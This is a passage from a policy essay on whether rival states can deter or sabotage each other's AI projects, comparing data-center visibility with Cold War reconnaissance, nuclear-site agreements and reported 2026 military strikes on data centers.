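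Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that projects may become harder to see as developers spread training over more sites or build underground. They point out that the United States could deliberately make its progress difficult to judge and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on what is forbidden. Because a threat of sabotage relies on the rival's projects being visible, it gives the rival a reason to hide them.

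### The replies

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility, sudden breakthroughs and acting too early on bad intelligence all raise the risk of war. They cite *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) for the last of these. They reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems. They argue that states will spy on each other's projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone calls it deterrence. In their view, discussing limits in advance and starting with small acts of sabotage should reduce misunderstandings.

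This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but leaves open whether MAIM makes it worse. Governments already have reasons to conceal military work. An announced policy of attacking visible projects would give them another, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not show that their safeguards would outweigh this added reason.

They have a better answer on timing. They say most projections put the time from automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to notice and react. If the change came faster, states could agree on an earlier limit to leave more margin. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But the victim of such an attack would notice its effects immediately, while automated research inside a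 rival's data center might have no visible effects until it had succeeded.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM concedes that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thinks this is not yet a problem because security is poor and there are few frontier data centers. The second reason has since weakened, as Epoch AI's database now lists 99 sites.

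Making sites invulnerable could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost all hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. In the worked example, hiding or hardening the sites lowers r for a limited strike, but a desperate government might then turn to a much larger attack, with a higher r and a far higher C.

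War games suggest that r may be low in any case. In the games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued at a slower pace. The sample is small and the players faced no real consequences. Still, if sabotage usually only delays a project, a state gains less from striking a visible site than the 0.8 in the table implies, and its threats will deter less.

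### Earlier limits, more openness or more resilience

MIRI would keep the threat but change what is forbidden to something outsiders can see, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing capacity in data centers. This limit would suit satellite monitoring, but it would also restrict computing unrelated to superintelligence and, as MIRI acknowledges, delay some of AI's benefits. A rival would have to accept the limit before anyone had shown that a particular project was dangerous.

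Others put less weight on threats. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, argues that the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how close the other is. She suggests a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that competition at that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Mueller lists ways a government can prevent attacks on its AI projects: conceal and harden its facilities, threaten retaliation, or reassure its rivals through openness. These methods conflict. Concealment, for example, removes much of the evidence that would reassure rivals.

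In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), the most recent of these proposals, proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down.

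In the worked example, a more resilient American industry lowers r for any potential attacker, even if every site is known. Defenses against Chinese AI weapons would lower L for the United States when it assesses China's data centers. If L fell from 100 to 50, known sites of unknown purpose would score 16, below the cost of striking, even though the United States would know no more about what happens inside them. China's fear of American data centers would remain unless it built comparable defenses.

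## The historical record: Open Skies, spy satellites and lists of nuclear sites

Rival governments argued about how much to show each other long before AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to let each other take photographs from the air. They photographed each other from space without permission and later agreed not to obstruct each other's satellites. India and Pakistan tell each other every year where their nuclear sites are. In each case, information that could reassure a rival could also help it plan an attack.

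### Eisenhower's offer in 1955

At a summit in Geneva on July 21, 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Eisenhower said that many earlier disarmament plans went further than inspectors could verify, so the two countries should start with inspection. Aerial photographs would help each side see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* includes the full speech.

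The Soviet leaders rejected the idea at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador, called their reaction "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, said the flights would only help intelligence services confirm their fragmentary information, and both sides would keep all their weapons. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the defense minister, that during the war he would have paid many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides.

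Both arguments were sound. A photograph that shows no bombers massing at an airfield is reassuring that day, but it also shows the airfield's location, which an attacker could use years later. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled that his father thought the Americans were looking for targets and feared they would attack sooner if they learned how weak Soviet defenses were.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) adds that the Soviet Union thought the United States had more to gain from mutual overflights. Soviet officials could already learn a lot about America from newspapers and published maps, while secrecy hid much of their own country. China has a similar advantage today with its data centers.

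### Satellites and the missile gap

The United States flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission from 1956 until Soviet air defenses shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful CORONA reconnaissance satellite returned film covering about 4.3 million square kilometers of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights combined.

At the time, many Americans believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. According to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, press reports credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of working launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), while the United States had none. Intelligence agencies were worried too. Their estimate from early 1960, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, considered three possible Soviet programs. With the fastest, Soviet planners could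 be highly confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* attributes the change to "new information", much of which came from CORONA. Historians now think the true number was about four. The same evidence supported the agencies' existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, so the news was better for the United States than for its European allies.

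The new estimate gave American leaders less to fear, but also more reason to think that a first strike might work. That month, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen circulated a study of a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's few long-range bombers and missiles. President Kennedy did not adopt it. In the terms of the worked example, the evidence lowered q, the fear of what the rival was about to do, but raised r, the share of the danger that a strike would remove.

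Satellites also supplied target data more directly. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes a series of satellites, first launched in 1960, that intercepted Soviet radar signals. American bomber planners used the results to locate the radars and work out how to avoid or jam them. The historian Aaron Bateman has used declassified documents to link satellite reconnaissance to more flexible American targeting late in the Cold War (summarized in Space Policy Institute, 2024). In the archives, however, "target" can mean a place for satellites to photograph rather than a place to bomb, as in the August 1960 "List of Highest Priority Targets, USSR" included in CIA's *Corona Between the Sun and the Earth*.

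Historians of the program generally think the satellites did more good than harm. *Corona* credits 145 American satellites with helping to stabilize East-West relations. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War. The missile gap supports this view, but the pictures calmed Americans because they showed far fewer Soviet missiles than Americans had feared.

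### What the 1972 agreements protected

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union trusted their satellites enough to base arms control on them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement signed the same day froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side instead relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the agreements called "national technical means" without defining the term. The United States did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978.

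Both agreements allow each side to use these means in accordance with international law and forbid the other to interfere with them. They also forbid deliberate concealment that impedes verification, with an exception for existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore keep the roof, even though it blocked the view from satellites.

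The rule still caused disputes. In the 1970s, the United States put shelters over some of its missile silos while crews worked on them. The Soviet Union complained that its satellites could not see what was going on underneath, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count silos much more easily than missiles in storage. But the images used to count silos also showed where they were, and each side aimed missiles at the other's silos. By the late 1970s, American planners feared that Soviet missiles were accurate enough to destroy most American silos.

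In 1979 President Carter proposed moving 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to hit. American crews would have periodically uncovered openings in the shelter roofs so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles, and then moved the missiles again. The Soviet Union could thus have verified the number of missiles without obtaining lasting target data. President Reagan canceled the plan in 1981, so it was never tested in practice.

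### The Open Skies Treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989. Both superpowers now had satellites, so most analysts expected them to learn little new from the flights. The flights would be more useful to the many European states that had no satellites. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States, Canada and 22 European nations signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

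The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) allows a member to fly an unarmed aircraft over any part of another member's territory, including military bases, after giving 72 hours' notice. The host's officials fly along and can propose changes to the route because of weather or safety, but they cannot put any area off limits. The treaty allows four kinds of sensor and bans equipment for intercepting electronic signals. Members must choose sensors that all of them can buy.

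| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it could show at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | Cooling units, generators and possibly individual fans |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm | Which cooling units are warm |
| Side-looking radar | 3 m | Buildings and large equipment, even at night or through cloud |

The treaty defines resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects look separate, so its 30 cm is not quite the same as a 30 cm pixel. At that limit, observers could locate sites and recognize military forces but could not see fine technical details such as the design of electronic equipment. A camera at the limit could probably take images good enough for Epoch AI's method of estimating a data center's power. The treaty's infrared limit is also much finer than the 3.5 meters of HotSat-2, although Graef, in *The withdrawal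 of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, reports that by 2021 members were using only the cameras.

The notice period gave a host country time to suspend a sensitive exercise. With similar notice, the owner of a data center could shut it down for a day but could not move the building.

The Open Skies Treaty set a quota of flights that each member had to accept every year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* lists 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for every other member. Any two members had equal rights to fly over each other but did not have to use them equally. In the first year's distribution, the United States was allotted eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which were allotted four over the United States.

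The observing and observed states each kept a copy of the images, and any other member could buy one. The crew could not transmit data during the flight, and officials sealed the film in the presence of both sides. Members therefore had images that both sides accepted as genuine. Commercial images lack this advantage, and the former State Department official Pranay Vaddi warned in 2020 that governments would dismiss them as doctored or biased.

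Treaty members had made 1,580 flights by the time Russia left, according to Russian figures in Xinhua's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Russia made 646 of them and accepted 449. In 2014, Ukraine invited extra flights to monitor activity along its border with Russia. Those flights gave other governments evidence about the conflict there, though they did not end it.

### Why the United States and Russia left

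The treaty's members argued about access for years. Davis writes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that in 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. Russia also closed a strip along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet has its headquarters. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of 505 km over Kaliningrad, but in May the United States announced that it would leave the treaty.

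The American government gave another reason that bears directly on target data. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using images from the flights to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, and that it had "weaponized the Treaty" (Defense One, 2020). In Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*, the head of American counterintelligence said that Russia had used the flights for years to collect intelligence on civilian infrastructure.

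The government published no evidence for this. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford said he could not discuss the details. He added that collecting such intelligence was "not a violation per se" but corroded trust. The treaty lets members use the images only for the treaty's purposes. Using them to plan strikes would seem to break it, but nobody can check what a government does with its copies.

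The treaty's defenders replied that Russia gained little from the flights. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the Navy's strategic missile programs, told Congress in 2016 that the flights were "of only incremental value" beyond Russia's other sources. Critics also saw a contradiction between the American claim that the flights gave Russia irreplaceable images and one official's statement that the flights were obsolete because anyone could download commercial satellite images in seconds.

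The critics' argument is strong where an attacker only needs a location, since power plants and dams do not move and appear on public maps. It is weaker for other details. A former senior American official told Reif and Bugos that the United States used the flights to follow Russian railways, which are hard to photograph in a single satellite pass, and to learn how Russia might transport nuclear warheads. An aircraft can follow a railway, pipeline or power line from end to end, so the flights could have helped Russian analysts in the same way. The American complaint was plausible, but the extra danger was probably small.

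The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on November 22, 2020. Russia then demanded written promises that the remaining members would not pass images of Russia to the United States. According to Graef, 16 European states rejected this ultimatum but were willing to keep talking. Russia left on December 18, 2021. According to TASS (2021), the Russian foreign ministry said the treaty's area would shrink by about 80 percent without the two countries. Each had objected to what a rival might do with the images. Sharing the images widely made them more useful as common evidence but also made it harder to control who received them.

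### Do reconnaissance satellites prevent attacks?

In *Spying from Space* (2021), the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether reconnaissance satellites make attacks less likely. They explain in an article for the Lowy Institute that they combined new data on which states owned such satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. States with satellites were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute, even after the researchers accounted for military and economic power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. The article does not give the size of the effect.

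Early and Gartzke think satellites help prevent war by making surprise attacks harder. An army that wants to invade has to mass troops and vehicles, which a satellite can see, so an attacker who knows this may not try. The satellite's owner also worries less about surprise and has less reason to strike first. Satellite information could help an aggressor too, but Early and Gartzke argue that an advantage both sides know about usually leads to concessions rather than war. A state has more reason to attack when its advantage is secret, because the defender would fix the weakness if it found out.

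It is hard to show that satellites cause the difference. Only a few states owned them for most of the period, and these differed from other states in many ways. The article's examples of factors the researchers controlled for do not include nuclear weapons, which the United States, the Soviet Union and China all had before they launched reconnaissance satellites. Governments that can build satellites also tend to have better warning systems and intelligence services. Statistical controls can reduce such problems, but nobody can assign satellites to states at random. However, states that expect an attack have more reason to buy satellites, which could make satellites look less protective than they are.

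Ukraine soon provided a difficult case. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not hide its military buildup and that losing the element of surprise might make President Putin hesitate. They also cautioned that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. After Russia invaded the next month, they responded in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as people commit crimes in front of security cameras. The invasion shows that a government may attack in full view if it expects to win anyway, though one war does not refute a statistical tendency. Satellite images also gave Ukraine target data during the war by helping it find Russian armored columns.

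The study is only indirect evidence about data centers. It tests whether states that own satellites suffer fewer attacks, while the owner of a data center wants to know what happens to a state whose rivals own satellites. Hitting one building also takes much less preparation than invading a country, so satellites would show little before an attack by a few missiles or drones, or by a group of saboteurs.

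### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan tell each other directly where their nuclear sites are. In the mid-1980s, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December 1988, the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect in 1991 and covers power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other places that hold nuclear fuel or significant amounts of radioactive material. Every January 1 since 1992, they have exchanged lists that give the latitude and longitude of each site, including after they fought in 1999 and in May 2025.

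The agreement has no inspections, and the governments do not publish the lists. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. A list can therefore reassure the other side about the listed sites but does not prove there are no others. The agreement does give a government a reason to declare a site, because the other side cannot later claim it did not know what it was bombing.

Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear installations, but the agreement may not be the reason. Both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate, and bombing a reactor could spread radioactivity across the border. The agreement shows that hostile states can exchange locations for decades without disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that a list would protect a site a rival badly wanted to destroy.

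### Osirak and Fordow

Iraq did not hide its Osirak reactor near Baghdad. France was building it under a public contract, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected the site. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on June 7, 1981. The Israeli government said it had to act before Iraq loaded the fuel, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactivity. Because Israel could follow the construction, it could tell how soon it had to strike. The inspections did not reassure Israel because inspectors could only report what Iraq had done so far, and Israel feared what Iraq would do later.

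After the attack, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had not committed to building a bomb before 1981, and that the attack led it to start a determined covert program. Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb anyway and that losing the reactor cost him years. Either way, the secret program was harder to attack. When the 1991 Gulf War began, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

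Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, after Iran had sent the IAEA a short notice about it. The plant was not yet enriching uranium, but Western intelligence services had watched the site for some time. Iran told the IAEA that its main enrichment plant at Natanz had been threatened with attack, and that it had chosen a protected site so that enrichment could continue after an attack.

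Other governments found Fordow before it was finished, so they had time to pressure Iran and negotiate. Inspectors visited within weeks, and Iran stopped enriching uranium there for several years under a 2015 agreement. The plant was hard to destroy because it was inside a mountain. American bombers attacked it in June 2025 with some of the largest conventional bombs in the world. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

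These cases suggest that attacks, and even threats of attack, encourage governments to hide or bury nuclear work. They do not show how often this happens, because a government that wants a bomb has other reasons for secrecy, including its treaty obligations and the risk of sanctions. Syria disguised a reactor at al-Kibar before anyone had attacked its program. Israel found it despite the disguise and destroyed it in 2007. Syria is not known to have built another, so an attack does not always lead to a bigger secret program. The effect probably depends on whether the government has the money, engineers and time to start again.

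### From missiles and reactors to data centers

Like a missile silo or a reactor, a large data center is fixed, expensive and slow to replace. Outsiders can count large data centers and watch their construction. This can correct exaggerated fears, as CORONA satellite images did in 1961, but it can also set a deadline for an attack, as at Osirak. Carter's plan to move missiles between shelters would not work for gigawatt data centers, because they cannot be moved.

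Photographs settled the missile gap debate because ICBM launchers have one purpose, and their number was most of what American leaders needed to know. A rival that counted large data centers would still not know what they were being used for. Nuclear reactors are a closer comparison because, like data centers, they have both peaceful and military uses. But inspectors can weigh nuclear fuel and take samples, while a calculation leaves no material to measure and its results can be deleted.

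AI data centers also differ from missiles in who owns them. Governments owned the missiles, so they could agree to limit them and let satellites count them. Most large AI data centers belong to companies, whose customers may come from many countries. India and Pakistan's agreement covers civilian power reactors, so civilian use would not rule out a similar agreement for data centers. But a government would first need legal power to collect the information from the companies. Some of the computing capacity its economy depended on might also be in another country, and it could not put those sites on its own list.

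The biggest change may be who has the pictures. In 1961 the American government controlled the CORONA photographs and could decide what to reveal. That monopoly had ended by April 1986, when news outlets broadcast images of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one (Wilson, 2021). Wilson cites a US Air Force report that counted 666 reconnaissance and remote-sensing satellites in 2018, belonging to 38 countries. A seller can still refuse a customer. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and France then stopped selling them. But cutting off a customer was easier when there were few sellers, and the customer keeps the images it already has.

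Most of the Cold War evidence comes from two governments that could destroy each other, so both had a strong reason not to use their target data. A small state or an armed group can now buy a picture of a data center without having signed any agreement about it, and may have much less to fear from retaliation.

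## The attacks on data centers in 2026

In 2026, governments at war attacked data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. Most of the buildings provided cloud computing and storage, and two in Russia also housed supercomputers for training AI. The attacks are the first direct evidence of how attackers use what they know about data centers and how much of the damage outsiders can see.

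### The strikes on Amazon in March

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby drone strike also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) quotes the company's March 2 statement blaming drones. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that water from firefighting caused further damage.

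AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that one accident should not stop them all. According to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the drones took two of the UAE region's three zones offline for more than a day, disrupting banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore some of the data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says this data was stored only at two of the damaged facilities. The monitoring service StatusGator reproduces a notice from Amazon that names a single zone in the UAE. By the time of the announcement, most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or copies.

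Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centers it has, but Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that such massive buildings are hard to hide. Some of their addresses were probably also public. Data Center Map, an online directory, now shows addresses and coordinates in some countries only to paying subscribers because of the situation in the Middle East, according to a notice on its *Stargate UAE* page. Anyone who copied the addresses earlier can still use them.

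It is less clear whether satellite images guided the drones. Resecurity's *GEOINT in the Iran War* claims that Iranian operatives located data centers and other infrastructure with Google Maps, OpenStreetMap and Wikimapia, and studied commercial satellite images before and after strikes. This would have been easy, but Resecurity sells security services and is the only source for the claim. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. It bases this on the accuracy of Iran's other strikes and on Iran's later statements, not on knowledge of any images Iran had.

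Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps told state media that it wanted to identify these data centers' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The legal site Just Security finds it unclear how bombing a building would reveal this, and knows of no public evidence that the attacks affected military operations. RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably did not know whether the United States or Israel used the sites for military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or the locations where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between sites.

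Iran therefore seems to have chosen the sites because of who owned them. Amazon has contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, and RUSI's analysts suggest that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest. An attacker with these aims needs to know where a building is and who owns it, but doesn't need to know what runs inside.

The same reasoning appears in a list of about 30 "new targets" that Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guard, published that month. Desmarais (2026), in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, reports that Tasnim chose most of them because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services in the region. Tasnim singled out four offices of Oracle, IBM and Google for allegedly serving "military entities". Several entries were ordinary company offices in Tel Aviv and Dubai. Satellite images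 would have been little help in drawing up the list, because they do not show who holds a military contract.

Satellite images also showed little of the damage. For SynMax's *Ground Truth* (2026), an imagery firm compared three-meter-resolution images of selected data centers in the UAE and Bahrain from March 1 and 2. It found a change at only one, on the roof of an AWS building. SynMax cautioned that the comparison could miss smaller effects, but thought any it had missed were manageable. Six months later, Amazon gave up on recovering the data. A picture of a roof cannot show soaked servers or a broken power supply. Amazon's public status page, which Iranian officers could also read, was much more informative.

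### The threat to Stargate UAE

On April 3, the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening the Stargate campus, an AI data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. According to TNW, the video shows a blurred satellite view of the desert, followed by sharp night-vision footage of the campus and the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." A Guard general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, promised the site's "complete and utter annihilation" if President Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

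Iran's claim to have found something secret was partly true. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* notes that the site did not appear on Google Maps. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the map in the video was correct.

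The project was not secret. Its partners had announced its planned size, and Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) had published a construction photograph from the state news agency six months before the threat. Anyone searching for the site knew that it was a gigawatt project near Abu Dhabi, a better lead than the county Epoch AI started from when it found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. Iranian intelligence also had other reasons to study the area, because the site is close to an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war. Keeping the site off public maps did not stop a hostile state from finding it, though it may have delayed amateurs.

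Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* now shows a satellite view of the campus. It projects that the site will have 1 GW of IT power and about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, more than Colossus 2 has today.

The video proves that Iran knew the location and had pictures of it. It does not show who took the pictures or whether Iran used them to find the site. Iran could have learned the location from an informant or a contractor's document and obtained the pictures later. Iran used the pictures to make its threat more believable, but releasing them also warned the owner, who could then add air defenses. Green and Long's theory treats this as the drawback of revealing a capability.

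The threat resembled Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal that states deter each other by threatening visible AI projects, but Iran's condition had nothing to do with AI. Iran was trying to protect its power plants by threatening expensive property that belonged to its enemy's companies and allies. TNW reported on April 6 that Iran had not carried out the threat, and Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction in late November. It is not known whether the video influenced any American decision.

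### Checking Iran's claims from space

Iran also claimed hits that others disputed or would not discuss. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes a strike around April 1, a day after the Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies. Amazon declined to comment. According to TNW, Iran said on April 2 that it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Dubai's media office denied it the same day.

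The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed after alleged Iranian attacks on ships on July 7, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. On July 21, the Revolutionary Guard announced that cruise missiles had destroyed what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. Satellites helped to check the claim.

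The Guard then released high-resolution satellite images of two damaged data centers, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Bloomberg News compared them with free Sentinel-2 images. The free images showed damage at both sites, and its location and timing were consistent with Iran's pictures. But the free images are coarse, and Bloomberg's analyst said they didn't show how extensive the damage was. They support Iran's claim that it hit the buildings but cannot confirm its claim that it destroyed them.

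The trade site ICT Business cites the conflict monitor ACLED, which recorded strikes on Askar on July 18 and 21 and on Zallaq on July 24. The Askar site is only partly Amazon's, since the Bahraini telephone company Batelco runs it and hosts Amazon's equipment there.

Independent images mattered because Iran's own could have been fake. The German broadcaster DW examined a before-and-after pair that supposedly showed Iranian damage to an American base. The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image, but AI had generated the "after" one. Verified commercial images showed that Iran really had attacked that base. Independent checks became harder during the war because the imagery company Planet Labs delayed its pictures of the region by up to 14 days, according to bne IntelliNews' *Satellites show extent of Iranian precision strikes*.

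BTW Media also reports that AWS's Bahrain region was already out of service in July because of earlier damage, and that AWS's status page showed no new impact. Iran attacked data centers whose customers had already lost service, and this information was publicly available from Amazon. Tom's Hardware reports that Iranian state media presented the attack as a response to alleged American strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant. Evidence that a site is idle can reassure a rival who fears its use, but it offers little protection from a government that wants to retaliate.

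### Images from an ally

A country at war may be able to get satellite images from another country instead of buying them or taking its own. In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Russia's satellites had helped Iran choose targets among American military sites. Iran has few imaging satellites, and Russia built the best known of them, Khayyam.

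The SatNews report shows how a state with few satellites can obtain target data from one with many. It concerns military facilities, so it is not evidence that Russian images helped Iran attack Amazon or find the Stargate campus. France could stop selling images to Iraq in 1990, but an American or European company has no influence over what Russia gives Iran. Images from an ally would be more useful against military equipment, which moves, than against a data center.

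### Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers on September 23. By October 8 it had damaged or destroyed facilities belonging to at least eight companies, some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) reports that at least eight of the data centers were in Kyiv and that the strikes caused widespread internet blackouts. Russia's defense ministry said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Russia has its own reconnaissance satellites, but no public evidence shows how it chose these buildings.

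Ukraine replied in October with five strikes in eleven days. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) gives their dates. Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) uses company statements to describe the effects at the three sites of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company.

| Date | Owner and place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
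| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire; operations "completely halted" |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Part of the infrastructure disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Completely offline |
| October 14 | Sberbank (Russia's biggest bank), Balakovo | A hit on a site still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations |
| October 18 | VKontakte (a social network), St. Petersburg | Few details from the company |

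The Sasovo data center was very public. It had occupied part of a machine-tool plant since 2014, and Yandex had announced that it housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Meduza reports that in September employees showed off the equipment and named the town where they worked. Ukraine could therefore have learned the site's location and something about its use without satellite images, and nobody has shown that it used any.

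On the day of the attack, Meduza reported that it was unclear whether Ukraine was aiming at the data center or at the plant, which also supplies defense companies. Ukraine's next four strikes make the data center the more likely target. Benson also reports that Kyiv described the attacks on Yandex as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets.

Outsiders could follow the results within hours. NASA's public fire-monitoring service showed a fire in Sasovo early that morning. Its satellite pixels are hundreds of meters wide, so it could not show which building was burning, which matters when a data center shares its grounds with a factory. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reports that Yandex's cloud service acknowledged a power outage without mentioning drones, while the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's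 network at about 70 percent of normal. Users of a cloud service can notice an outage even if the provider does not disclose its cause.

The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. Yandex and the other companies had restored most services by November 11, but full repairs could take up to six months. About 3 percent of the affected cloud customers' data is permanently lost.

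The harm depended heavily on where each country kept its data. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, according to ABC News, and then lost three in four days. Russian law requires companies to store data inside the country, which left them fewer places to put copies. Ukraine had moved critical data to servers in allied European countries. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had a similar advantage if they kept copies in another region. These precautions reduce what an attacker gains from knowing where a data center is, and do not require secrecy.

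### Why these attacks were not preemption

The attackers struck during wars that had already begun, and the reasons they gave were retaliation and the data centers' alleged military role. They were not trying to stop a rival from winning an AI race. A state at peace that strikes a rival risks starting a war, and that risk is part of C in the worked example. These governments were already fighting, so striking one more target added much less to C. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether a state at peace would bomb a rival's data center.

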